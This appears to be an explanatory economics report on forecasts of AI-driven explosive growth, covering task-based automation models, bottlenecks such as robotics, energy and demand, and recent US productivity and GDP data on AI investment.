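Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that computing would soon overcome these limits. He defines a singularity as beginning when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. In an illustrative simulation, the number of workers stays constant, the technology in capital improves by 10 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above one, capital earns a growing share of income as it gets cheaper, and it helps to produce more capital. Growth speeds up slowly and becomes extremely high after about 70 years. With an elasticity below one, capital's share shrinks and growth in output per person falls towards zero.

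Nordhaus derived six tests from this model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab repeats three of them with current data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | ambiguous | not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | no | no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | yes, but about a century from a singularity | still rising |
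| Capital grows ever faster than output | no | not tracked |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | yes, but more than a century away | rising |
| Official statistics miss a surge in productivity | no | not tracked |

The dates come from extending trends. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income. Capital's actual share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100. But a singularity is by definition an acceleration, so extending a linear trend is a poor way to date one. Nordhaus also warned that economists do not fully understand why capital's share has risen, and that housing or measurement errors may explain much of the rise.

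Some of the failed tests are also weaker evidence than others. Stanford dropped the test of the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. If machines could work without people, each unit of capital would eventually produce more, and the ratio would fall. Hanson noted in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that the data contradicted four of the six predictions in an early draft. Those failures count against this particular model, which assumes that computing improves at a steady rate and the elasticity never changes. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with much stronger assumptions than Roodman's.

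The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation" in recent data on its twelve indicators, but it rates the evidence from capital's share of income as strong. Capital's share was already rising long before modern AI, and because the rating compares recent data with the level around 2010, a continuation of that trend can be enough for a strong rating.

### Where past growth came from

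In Nordhaus's model, growth can explode only if capital is a good substitute for labour. Alternatively, tasks may be poor substitutes for one another while machines keep taking over more of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to explain US growth since 1950 and project future growth. They warn in their March 2026 draft that "the numbers may change".

Their task model resembles that of Korinek and colleagues, but with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 instead of 0.5. A firm switches a task to machines once they become cheaper than people, so automation saves little at first, and the benefit comes as machines continue to improve faster than people. Suppose a person does a job for $10 and the cost of using a machine falls gradually from $12 to $10. The firm saves nothing at the moment of the switch. But if machines improve 3.6 percent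 a year faster than people, after ten years the machine does the job for about $7, when a person would still cost $10.

This gives a simple way to divide up the growth of total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP growth = gains common to all tasks + capital share × machines' extra gains

1.2 percent ≈ −0.1 percent + 0.35 × 3.6 percent

Jones and Tonetti have to infer the common gains, which include people getting better at a given task. Measured labour productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation contributed to this growth by letting the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which at an elasticity of 0.3 explains about 2.4 points of growth (1.7 ÷ 0.7). This leaves no growth to attribute to people improving at their work. That result is less surprising because the official figures already subtract the effect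 of better education. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today is probably little better than a graduate in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

The paper calculates the 3.6 points as a lower limit, assuming that firms tend to automate the tasks on which they spend the most labour. It supports this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. Across the sectors studied, machines improved faster than people by at least 3.2 points a year in farming and 9.5 in computer manufacturing.

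The model also explains why, in conventional growth accounting, the productivity of US capital appears to have fallen by 1 percent a year since 1950. Firms spread their machines over more and more tasks, which left less capital for each task, even though the machines themselves did not get worse.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of later TFP growth would have disappeared, and TFP would have risen by only about 12 percent by 2023, whereas it actually rose about 2.4-fold. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and the rest of the economy would have limited output. If automation had instead stopped in 1987, later TFP growth would have been about half lower in retail and software, and a fifth lower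 in computer manufacturing.

In this account, better computers contributed to growth mainly when people found new tasks for them. A 50-million-fold improvement in what computers already did would have achieved little by itself.

### A language model as the measuring instrument

The accounting depends on how many tasks machines have taken over, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far each was automated in different decades. They call this their "heroic measurement". The resulting estimates of the automated share of tasks in US private business are 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

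The instructions could have pushed these figures upwards. They ask for tasks that people could do in principle, but they also tell the model not to neglect tasks that are now fully mechanised, and give painting car bodies as an example. The version for car manufacturing also asks what fraction of farms have automated each task, a phrase apparently left over from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times.

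The 87 percent result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast tasks moved to machines. If they moved only half as fast, the machines' minimum lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Nearly all TFP growth could then come from better workers, better products or other sources, and the result would no longer hold. Lowering the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.1 matters less, because freezing automation would still remove at least 57 percent of TFP growth.

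Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes "around half" of past economic growth to automation. This may be consistent with the 87 percent, because annual growth is 1.0 percentage point lower in the frozen economy. That loss is most of TFP growth but only about half of the 2 percent growth in output per person.

### What infinitely productive machines would add

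Weak links also limit what AI can add if it becomes perfect at some tasks and useless at the rest. Jones and Tonetti derive the limit by dividing the economy into tasks *A*, which AI will do, and tasks *B*, which stay as they are. With an elasticity of substitution *σ* below one, output *Y* follows this rule:

*Y*^(−*k*) = *a* × *A*^(−*k*) + *b* × *B*^(−*k*), where *k* = (1 − *σ*)/*σ*

The constants *a* and *b* reflect how important each group is. If markets are competitive, each term on the right, as a fraction of the total, equals that group's share of spending. When AI makes the *A* tasks infinitely productive, *A* becomes infinite and its term falls to zero. If the *A* tasks had a share *s* of spending, the total shrinks by that share:

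new *Y*^(−*k*) = (1 − *s*) × old *Y*^(−*k*)

Solving for output gives:

new *Y* ÷ old *Y* = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

With an elasticity of 0.5, the last exponent is one. If the perfected tasks account for a third of spending, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (2/3), or 1.5. The table applies the formula to software and to cognitive work. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP, or half of all pay.

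| Elasticity of substitution | Infinitely productive software | Infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2.0% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6.2% | +238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

(Jones and Tonetti give 18 percent for cognitive work at 0.3, but their formula gives 19.)

The software result is small at every elasticity below one in the table. The result for cognitive work ranges from about ten years of ordinary growth to more than a tripling of output, so it depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists have not settled. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 partly because a review of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about that value. Other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that all these figures overstate the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating new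 tasks. Nordhaus, however, could not reliably distinguish the elasticity between capital and labour from one.

The formula also understates the gain from automating cognitive work, because it assumes that nothing else changes. If AI did all that work, half of the labour force, measured by pay, would be free to do something else. If those workers moved into the remaining human jobs and were as productive there as the people already doing them, output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19, assuming an elasticity of 0.3. Once the capital stock had grown in line with output, the gain would be about 170 percent. The true figure would be lower, because many of the workers would be less productive in their new jobs, but 19 percent is an estimate of the immediate effect and a poor guide to the economy twenty years later. Jones and Tonetti present the formula as a warm-up exercise, and workers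 do move between tasks in their full model.

### Two simulations of the coming decades

In the full model, output funds research that improves machines, which then take over more tasks. Ideas get harder to find at a rate based on research by Bloom and colleagues. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two speeds of machine improvement, starting in 2020.

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve like computers |
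|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth per person later | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

If AI continues past patterns, the extra income in 2060 equals about six years of ordinary growth, and growth speeds up so gradually that it would be hard to notice. The other simulation models AI as a break with the past. It produces explosive growth, but only after about forty years, because the last human tasks take that long to disappear. It also has US output per person growing by 4.2 percent a year in the first half of the 2020s, which did not happen, so the break would have to start later than the model assumes.

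In both simulations, the final outcome depends on the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In a middle case, human tasks dwindle towards zero but never quite vanish. When AI continues past patterns, the three cases look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth data in those decades which one the economy was in.

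In the middle case, growth keeps accelerating while capital's share of income stays near 37 percent. A stable share in Nordhaus's test would therefore not rule out an acceleration.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in one number, which can be approximated from the data:

strength ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − *σ*)) ÷ growth of total output

0.98 ≈ (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3

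In the middle case, growth eventually explodes if the strength is above one. If the strength is below one and population keeps growing, growth settles at a steady rate. The exact strength is 0.95 for past patterns, which implies growth of 19 percent a year in the very distant future, and 2.06 for computers. If the elasticity were 0.5, the approximation would give a strength of 1.3 even for past patterns. But in a simplified version of the model, growth would still take about 170 years to explode, compared with 23 years in the computer case. The elasticity can therefore change whether growth eventually explodes without bringing fast growth much closer.

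The projections have changed from draft to draft. Jones and Tonetti's January draft put income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend if AI continued past patterns. The March draft put it at 13 percent, and slides Jones presented in May put it at 15 percent. Projected growth for 2040 in the computer case rose from just under 10 percent in March to 13 percent in May. These revisions are small compared with the gap between the two cases, which comes entirely from different assumptions about how fast machines improve.

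### Do the old numbers still apply?

Critics object that Jones and Tonetti measured the speed of automation in a period when no machine could do general cognitive work. The blog Bayesian Investor points out that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from modern AI. The blog forecasts that robots will match people at general labour by about 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour, though energy and other physical limits could still slow growth.

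AI gives no obvious reason for the elasticity to change, since a hospital with perfect diagnoses still needs someone to treat the patients. Old estimates of the elasticity therefore remain a reasonable but imprecise guide. The speed of automation, however, depends directly on what machines can do, so a technology that learns many kinds of work could make automation faster than it was in the past.

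The growth scenarios of Korinek and colleagues show how large that break might be. In their extreme scenario, by 2030 AI has taken over about 27 percent of the work people used to do. The same change would take more than 18 years at the historical rate of 1.7 percent of human tasks a year, and more than seven years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies define tasks differently, but it suggests that even Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation is not an upper limit on what AI could do.

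*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) lists several ways to update the model. One is to let companies aim their research at bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines across all tasks, whereas real companies gain most from automating whatever has become scarce and expensive. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies a related mechanism, in which machines improve by collecting data as they work. When tasks are poor substitutes, firms put more capital into the tasks where machines have the least data. Machines then learn most in the tasks where they are weakest, which makes full automation possible even though every task is essential.

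This weakens the argument that a low elasticity must keep growth slow. But companies have always had an incentive to automate expensive work, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already reflects their efforts. Bottlenecks would disappear faster than before only if AI also made the remaining tasks easier to automate. That is plausible for work done at a computer, but much less certain for nursing or rewiring an old building.

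Coey also suggests counting AI agents as a separate kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment in AI. The task model already allows machines to replace people completely, so relabeling them would change nothing by itself. But the number of agents could grow much faster than the general stock of machines and buildings, as the tripling of AI compute in 2025 shows. This faster growth would matter a great deal if agents could do the tasks people still do.

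The most serious omission is that the model doesn't distinguish between kinds of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves its own software, which is central to the work of Davidson and colleagues. Coey accepts that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to build.

In the May slides, Jones expects AI, despite weak links, to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Jones and the critics disagree largely about timing, which the history of computing cannot settle. That history is good evidence that more compute adds little to growth while computers keep doing the same tasks, but it doesn't show how quickly AI will learn new ones.

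Computers' share of income may show earlier than GDP whether AI is taking over human tasks. If AI mainly makes existing computer work cheaper, the share should keep falling as the price of compute drops. If AI takes over human tasks quickly, the share should rise, as it did in the late 1990s, and go well above its old peak of 4.3 percent. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers' share of income falls by about four percentage points by 2030. If most of that income went to the owners of computing equipment, their share would roughly double from today's 3 percent.

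## What could hold growth back even if AI can do most work?

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026) that double-digit growth within the next 10 to 15 years would require five separate assumptions to hold at once. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year more reasonable. Imas directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind. Neither economist dismisses the technology, though Moll has staked $40,000 against very fast growth in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

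Moll and Imas also calculate that if growth were 16.6 percent a year, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. If growth instead stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 14 percent over the next ten to reach the level that a steady 10 percent would have produced. Their own estimate of 4 to 5 percent is far from pessimistic, since it would leave a country 34 to 54 percent richer after 15 years than 2 percent growth would.

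Some obstacles cap how far output can rise, while others delay the rise. The table shows average growth for different combinations of the two.

| Total rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11.6% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 8-fold | 23% | 11% | 5.3% |
| 100-fold | 58% | 26% | 12% |

A long enough delay can prevent double-digit growth even if AI eventually makes everyone eight times as rich.

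### Slow adoption

New technology has usually taken decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison's first central power station in New York opened in 1882, but the large productivity gains from electric factories came only in the 1920s. Intel began selling microprocessors in 1971, but US productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, and then only modestly. The economist Diane Coyle puts broadband's contribution to US growth in the late 1990s at roughly one percentage point in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026).

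Most large companies already use AI, but few have changed much. McKinsey's *Growth favors the bold* reports that nearly 90 percent of companies regularly use AI in at least one part of the business, but only 37 percent of respondents see any effect on operating profit. A survey of 6,000 executives by Nicholas Bloom and coauthors, summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), found that about 70 percent of firms use AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

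US figures by industry are lower. In May 2026, 40 percent of information technology firms and 37 percent of professional services firms reported using AI, compared with 24 percent in real estate, according to Export Finance Australia's *Artificial intelligence provides upside for growth and productivity*. None of these surveys shows how much of a firm's work AI does.

Using AI for single tasks may be much easier than reorganising a company around it. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes research in which Imas and coauthors distinguish competence at individual tasks from coordination within firms. An AI system might assess an insurance claim in a minute, but the customer gains little if the claim then waits a week for a manager's approval. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) describes a book in which three economists similarly argue that the messiest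 jobs, not the hardest, are the most likely to survive AI.

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to buy motors and rearrange their buildings to use electricity, whereas most firms can use AI over the internet connection they already have. Customers can also increase their spending on AI very quickly, as Anthropic's revenue growth in early 2026 showed. If AI learns to coordinate work in addition to doing it, it could carry out much of the reorganisation that firms need itself, and new companies could start without old departments to reorganise.

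Adoption lags are therefore a strong argument against double-digit growth in the next five years, but a weaker argument against it in the 2040s. Growth after adoption depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that the light bulb, for example, raised productivity growth only while it was spreading.

### Physical work

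About 38 percent of US workers, or roughly 60 million people, have jobs outside the cognitive occupations that Korinek and colleagues expect AI to affect. Replacing them would take robots, which are still scarce. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments quadrupled in 2026 but most of the machines are still in labs and showrooms.

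About five million industrial robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). But most repeat a few movements at a fixed station, so they cannot take over the work of a plumber or a nurse.

Manufacturers could build enough humanoid robots fairly quickly. Another quarter like the last one would bring shipments for 2026 to about 54,000. If shipments then quadrupled every year, companies would have built more than 60 million humanoids by the end of 2031. If shipments only doubled every year, reaching that total would take until 2036. Nobody knows whether the robots would be good enough to do the jobs by then.

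Cost may be a bigger problem. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which people invest in AI workers, and estimate its growth rate roughly as:

growth = 1,262 × saving rate × (cost per AI worker in dollars)^(−0.7)

30 percent ≈ 1,262 × 0.2 × 15,000^(−0.7)

The $15,000 is Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 estimate of the cost of the computing equipment and electricity needed to match one human brain. The formula ignores wear and leaves out robots, although they mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the formula would give growth of only 7 percent a year. Free computing would raise this to just 8 percent, because nearly all the cost would be in the robot.

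Seven percent is too low a forecast, because many AI workers would not need a robot body and a robot can work three shifts a day. If each robot replaced three workers, the same formula would give 13 percent. Mass production should also make robots cheaper, and robots could eventually build other robots. The researcher Damon Binder argues that AGI will set off such an "industrial explosion". Grilo (2026) objects in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analysis shows this explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood".

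The need for physical work seems likely to delay faster growth for a long time but not prevent it permanently, because investment can increase the number of robots and lower their price. The delay could still keep growth below 10 percent for most of the period that Moll and Imas consider.

### Land, energy and human company

Land and energy are limited, but people use so little of both that there is plenty of room to use more. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They put human energy use at about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in one passage and a ten-thousandth in another.

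If built-up land had to grow in proportion to output, output could rise about 67-fold before the land ran out, which would take 16 years at 30 percent growth a year. That would mean building over every farm and forest, so the practical limit would come sooner unless buildings became taller or output needed less space.

Energy is more likely to slow growth than to cap it within a few decades. If world output grew by 10 percent a year and each unit of output needed 2 percent less energy every year, total energy use, including factories, transport and heating as well as data centres, would triple in 15 years. Supply would have to grow by almost 8 percent a year, compared with 1 to 2 percent in recent decades. More of the new output could be software or advice, which take less energy to produce than steel, but building robots would raise the energy needed per unit of output.

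The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* raises a more theoretical objection. In models where AI replaces labour, growth keeps accelerating only if output more than doubles when every input the economy can produce doubles. The essay calls this condition a knife edge and the forecast of explosive growth a trivial consequence of it.

Growth can accelerate under a wider range of conditions than this suggests, because growth also brings new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, for growth to accelerate, a 1 percent increase in machines, AI workers and other reproducible inputs has to raise output directly by only about 0.68 percent, with better technology adding the rest. In a simple model, growth can therefore accelerate unless land, minerals and other fixed inputs account for more than 32 percent of production. That threshold is based on past returns to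 US research. If those returns were only a third as high, fixed inputs would stop the acceleration if they accounted for little more than a tenth of production.

People may also want some services from other people, however good the machines are. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, yet fans still pay to watch people play. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and Philip Trammell, identifies the "relational sector" as an early candidate for what will stay scarce. That sector may include therapy and teaching.

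Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise if only humans could do some tasks, all workers moved into those tasks, and machines did the rest at almost no cost. If the human-only tasks make up a quarter of today's work and are very poor substitutes for the rest, with an elasticity of substitution of one third, output rises eightfold. They consider a human-only share of 5 to 10 percent and an elasticity of 0.7 more realistic, which would allow output to rise more than 2,000-fold. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, a human-only share of 10 percent would limit the rise to about 27-fold.

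These figures are large enough for decades of fast growth, but they depend on the human-only share staying small. As people get richer, they might want more personal attention instead of more machine-made goods. If half of all work had to stay human, output could rise only 2.8-fold in the same calculation with an elasticity of one third. That is about 7 percent a year if spread over 15 years.

### Who buys the output?

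Most growth models assume that people buy whatever the economy can produce. In a piece published by the Bennett School of Public Policy, Coyle complains that few economic studies of AI address what the higher productivity will be for. This question becomes more urgent if most income moves from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to owners of capital, who save much more.

Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* illustrates how a lack of demand could hold growth back, using an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and can't buy food. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200 in total, so most of the machines stand idle.

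A numerical version shows how large the fall could be. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20. Workers get 60 percent of income, so on average people spend 62 cents of an extra dollar. They also spend a baseline amount of 38, whatever their income:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of extra income spent)

100 = 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62)

AI then reduces the labour share to 5 percent. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. The share of extra income spent drops to 23.5 percent, and output falls to about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

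The example exaggerates how easily a falling labour share reduces output. With these numbers, output would start to fall as soon as the labour share dropped below 57 percent. But in the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share falls to 56 percent by 2030 while GDP rises by 8.3 percent. The results differ because the simple version of Imas's model leaves out investment. When owners save instead of buying fish, they can lend the money to someone who builds a factory, and building it creates demand too.

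Investment can replace consumption if enough projects earn a return. In a second version of the model, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep output at 100. Imas calls this unrealistic without many more profitable opportunities. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output drops to about 37.

Korinek and Suh's forecast of 18 percent growth depends on a similar level of investment, 56 percent of output. That investment is profitable in their model because capital earns 40 percent a year. Heavy saving can therefore lead to a slump or a boom, depending on how much the new machines can earn. Companies that build machines can sell them to one another for a long time, but investors have to expect that someone will eventually want the final product.

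Actual investment is far from these levels. Industry participants expect AI-related investment to rise from $500 billion to $3–4 trillion by 2030, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). That would be about 3 percent of world output, enough to offset only a modest fall in consumption.

Automation could also slow growth by reducing saving. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for retirement, and those savings fund the economy's capital. In the model, longer-lasting software first raises national income by 7.8 percent. Later, old code competes with new programmers, wages fall by 25 percent, and the young save less. The capital stock shrinks by 65 percent, and national income ends up 4.2 percent below where it started. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves everyone permanently better off.

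Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, although weak demand could keep growth near the low end of forecasts. One reason is that people keep finding new things to want. Imas cites artificial light, whose price fell by a factor of 40,000 in two centuries, as a need that people eventually satisfied, but a reader replied that light use per person had still risen about 13,000-fold. Governments could also restore demand by giving citizens a share of capital income, as Alaska does with its oil fund. Policy could therefore fix weak demand fairly quickly, but not a shortage of robots or power stations.

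### Security failures and deliberate limits

Companies may not use AI that can do a job but cannot be trusted with it. A bank might let an AI agent prepare payments but still require an employee to approve each one, because a single successful attack could cost more than the agent saves. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such problems as an increase in the share of work that people have to do. If people have to supervise or make decisions in a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity is one third, they find it quite plausible that explosive growth would not happen.

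They use the same two numbers when discussing human-made goods, but there they stress that an eightfold rise in output in less than a decade would be explosive. The two passages differ mainly in emphasis. An eightfold rise averages 30 percent a year only if it takes less than eight years, and new security checks would tend to slow it down.

Governments could also slow AI on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu list three ways to do it:

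- restrict very large training runs, for instance those above 10^27 operations
- require human supervision in places such as courts and hospitals
- use copyright law to limit the data available for training

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that rules restricting AI would hold worldwide for decades, because the economic and military rewards for breaking them would be enormous. From the 1780s, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and people anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had abandoned the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been only partly effective, more than the regulation of nuclear energy, which has held back an industry.

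Limits on training runs also weaken as software improves. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match today's results after five years with 0.4 percent of the calculations. Rules about how AI is used are easier to enforce, because a hospital, for example, cannot easily hide that it has replaced its doctors. A country can also slow its own growth with such rules without other countries' agreement.

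The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI would mainly delay economic gains. If slower development stretched an eightfold rise in output from 10 years to 20, average annual growth would fall from 23 to 11 percent. People would eventually be just as rich, and developers would have more time to fix the security failures that might otherwise keep companies from using AI at all.

### How Erdil and Besiroglu rate the objections

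In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu assessed nine objections to explosive growth (over 30 percent a year). They use "unlikely" to mean a 10 to 33 percent chance that an objection blocks such growth, and "very unlikely" to mean a 1 to 10 percent chance.

| Objection | Rating | Main effect if true |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | unlikely | delay |
| Shortages of land, energy or capital | unlikely | delay at first, cap later |
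| Slow automation | unlikely | delay |
| AI that is hard to control | unlikely | delay, or cap if people must always supervise |
| Statistics that miss the growth | unlikely | neither, growth is only hidden |
| Research harder than expected | very unlikely | cap on the growth rate |
| Preference for human-made goods | very unlikely | cap |
| No acceleration from past technologies | very unlikely | neither, a reason for initial doubt |
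| Limits of physics | very unlikely | cap, but far off |

Objections that are each unlikely to block explosive growth could together be likely to block it. If the objections were independent, with a 20 percent chance for each "unlikely" one and 5 percent for each "very unlikely" one, there would be only a 27 percent chance that none of them blocked explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not (33 to 66 percent) if AGI arrives. Their estimate is higher because they expect the obstacles to be correlated, since very capable AI would help people get around several at once. They call anything below 20 percent unreasonably low.

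Evidence since 2023 has weakened the objection that automation will be slow, at least for work at a computer. Erdil and Besiroglu thought full automation might need up to ten billion times as much training compute as the first AI with a noticeable economic effect, and that this gap could take 30 to 40 years at most to close. Effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, which would close the gap in ten years. Even if spending stayed flat, better chips and software would close it in about fifteen.

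There is much less evidence about physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu name robotics as a plausible cause of a long delay and list the cost of robots among their open questions. Three years later, most humanoid robots are still in labs and showrooms, so the question remains open. The objection about capital also looks somewhat stronger now, because shortages of memory chips and electrical power are already slowing data centre construction.

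Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds are compatible with the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas expect, because the first forecast runs to the end of the century and the second only to 2041. If good, cheap robots took thirty years to arrive, growth could not reach double digits by 2041, but it could still do so in the more than forty years left in the century.

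## Is AI visible in output and productivity statistics yet?

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice as fast as in the second. The government had first estimated 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the faster growth to stronger consumer spending and business investment, including AI data centres and software. But the economy had barely grown at the end of 2025, and it grew by an ordinary 2.2 percent over the last four quarters.

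Labour productivity shows a similar pattern. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, and cover private business outside farming.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
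| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the weak years before the pandemic, leaving output per hour about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old pace. But the recent growth rate is only about the average since 1947. The quarterly figure is also unreliable. A month before its latest estimate, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had put quarterly growth at 3.6 percent. Its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had put growth for the year at 2.1 percent, since revised to 2.4 percent. That revision of 0.3 percentage points is three times the yearly boost that the Congressional Budget Office expects from AI.

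AI can affect output and productivity statistics in three ways. Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre, an AI developer rents it to sell a chatbot, and an accounting firm uses the chatbot to finish more tax returns. The construction adds to GDP at once, as investment. The developer's sales count as output of the AI industry. Only the additional tax returns are a productivity gain from using AI.

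*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), looks for all three. It finds a surge in data centre investment and very fast growth in AI developers' revenue, but only a small effect on productivity so far. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

### How much data centres add to growth

Companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese summary of the staff paper. Based on projects announced by May 2026, Carollo and colleagues estimate in their middle scenario that data centre investment will pass an annual rate of $880 billion by the end of 2027, more than 2 percent of GDP. They estimate that about half of that spending goes to imports.

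Imports matter because statisticians calculate GDP from spending:

GDP = domestic spending + exports − imports

If a US company pays local builders $20,000 and buys a $50,000 server from abroad, domestic spending rises by $70,000. Statisticians subtract the $50,000 because the server was made abroad, so US GDP rises by $20,000. The subtraction does not mean that the import made the country poorer.

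Many of the largest estimates of AI's contribution leave this step out. In October 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that the US economy would have grown at a rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of that year without investment in information technology, according to Slashdot's *Without Data Centers, GDP Growth Was 0.1%*. S&P Global attributed 80 percent of the growth in private domestic demand in the same period to data centres and related technology, but warned that much of the hardware was imported. More recently, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

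Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, another Federal Reserve staff publication, do subtract imports. By their method, spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to the news site Harici. Without the 0.45-point subtraction for net imports of computers and parts, the contribution would have been about 1.2 points. The 0.73-point figure still overstates AI's contribution, because it includes ordinary software and office computers.

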